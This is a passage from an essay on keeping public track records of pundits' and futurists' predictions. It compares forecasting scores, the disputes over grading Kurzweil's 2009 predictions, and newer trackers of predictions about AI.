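The whole Future Perfect team has a longer record. It got 13 of its 22 predictions right in 2021, according to *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right* (Matthews, Samuel and Piper, 2021). For 2022, Vox counted 12 right, two partly right and six wrong, which leaves two of its 22 predictions unaccounted for. Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) reports only four misses, but Vox counted a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50 percent, so a correct forecast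 made at 51 percent counted as much as one made at 99 percent.

The fairest comparison is Alexander's 2022 contest, because it used the same questions for everyone. It had 508 entrants and 71 questions, some of them adapted from Yglesias and Vox's Future Perfect. On the questions they had answered, Yglesias placed at the 46th percentile and Future Perfect at the 17th. The average of all the entrants' forecasts placed at the 84th. Alexander said he had calculated the Yglesias and Vox figures quickly and hadn't double-checked them, and the entrants had forecast a few weeks later than Yglesias and Vox. Still, the result suggests that Yglesias was about as good as a typical reader who enters forecasting contests, which is more useful to know than his hit rate.

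### Does being recorded make people more precise?

There is little evidence that keeping score changes how people speak, and it comes mostly from people who chose to do it. After his forecasts did terribly in 2021, Yglesias wrote that keeping the exercise in mind had made him somewhat more restrained than the average pundit. Two years later he described explicit predictions as a check on the temptation to say interesting things without asking whether they are true. Nobody seems to have studied whether Public Figures changed how anyone spoke.

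There are good reasons to expect the opposite from people who didn't volunteer. In Tangle's *19 more predictions about the future*, a journalist who got 12 of 18 predictions right complains that forecasting has little upside because critics can use the misses against the forecaster. A politician can also stay off the site by being vague.

Alpha Pundit handled vague predictions better. Under Tetlock's rules, a vague prediction was assigned a probability, and the pundit could change it only by giving a different one. Metaculus could have done something similar by asking users to estimate the probability each quotation implied and publishing the range of estimates beside it. Public figures would have complained, but the method would have worked if they gave their own probabilities in response.

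### Kurzweil's 86 percent

People can be generous when they grade their own predictions. Karnofsky's list links to evidence that a famous ESPN analyst edited old draft rankings to make them look better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are in a book that anyone can check, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but people still disagree about how many came true.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 147 of his own predictions. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", a total of 127, or 86 percent. He rated 17 partially correct and three wrong. "Essentially correct" included predictions he expected to come true within a few years, reasoning that he had made his predictions by decade.

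In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the nine volunteers' ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 46 percent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A second group, recruited through another website, gave harsher ratings, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

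Kurzweil's allowance for near misses explains little of the gap, since without it he would still have claimed 78 percent. More of it probably comes from how people interpret the wording. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted iPods worn as pins. He had also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he counted that as correct because a few such products existed, though a stricter reader would have expected people to be using them.

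The graders also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment that counted 108 predictions in the book. Kurzweil's later count was 147, and Armstrong's was 172. One volunteer noted that the book predicts intelligent roads for long-distance travel but says local roads will still be mostly conventional, which would be one miss and one very easy hit if counted separately.

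Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. "Acceptable" is hard to check because nobody had asked other people in the 1990s to forecast the same things. A crowd forecast from 1999 would have been more useful than another round of grading. The strongest argument for the Metaculus approach is that it collects comparison forecasts before the outcomes are known.

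### Other ways of keeping the record

Unlike Public Figures, Karnofsky's list includes only track records that somebody has already tabulated. He judges them mostly by calibration. He rates Alexander's among the good ones, but Metaculus's only "OK-to-pretty-good", because its forecasters seemed to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. The list is quick to read and fairly hard to game, but few of the politicians and executives who interested Metaculus could be included, because they don't give probabilities.

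*Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, proposes a site much closer to Public Figures. Users would submit predictions that influential people had made in interviews, posts and podcasts, moderators would check them, and readers could look up anyone's full history, whether or not that person had agreed to it. Metaculus had built much of this more than four years earlier, but the post presents it as something existing platforms lack and mentions Metaculus only as a source of forecasts to import.

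The post handles vague claims differently. The site would either make them specific or let judges give a rough impression of whether the person had been right, marked as uncertain. With rough impressions, the site could include many more claims, but the Kurzweil gradings show how much such impressions depend on who is judging. The author tried to build the site with an AI coding tool and found it too difficult for one sitting.

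Smaller projects already track or check individual people's predictions. AI Prophecy Index tracks 22 predictions by Shulman, 22 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. *How did Leo do* (2026) used the AI model Claude to check the main claims of a 165-page essay by Aschenbrenner, and a reader soon disputed one of the revenue figures. This kind of grading could make it easy to go through everything a person has written, which would largely solve the selection problem, but it doesn't help when predictions lack probabilities. Trey Causey, who also started a collection of testable AI claims in 2026, decided not to score them, partly because many will take years to test.

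The LessWrong post also raises two concerns about such a site succeeding. Readers might defer to whoever had the best record instead of thinking about the arguments, and someone could build up a good record and then use it to mislead people when it mattered most. The author thinks this is manageable as long as people don't put all their trust in a few top forecasters. Most records on Metaculus are so short that the top few forecasters could easily owe their rank to luck.
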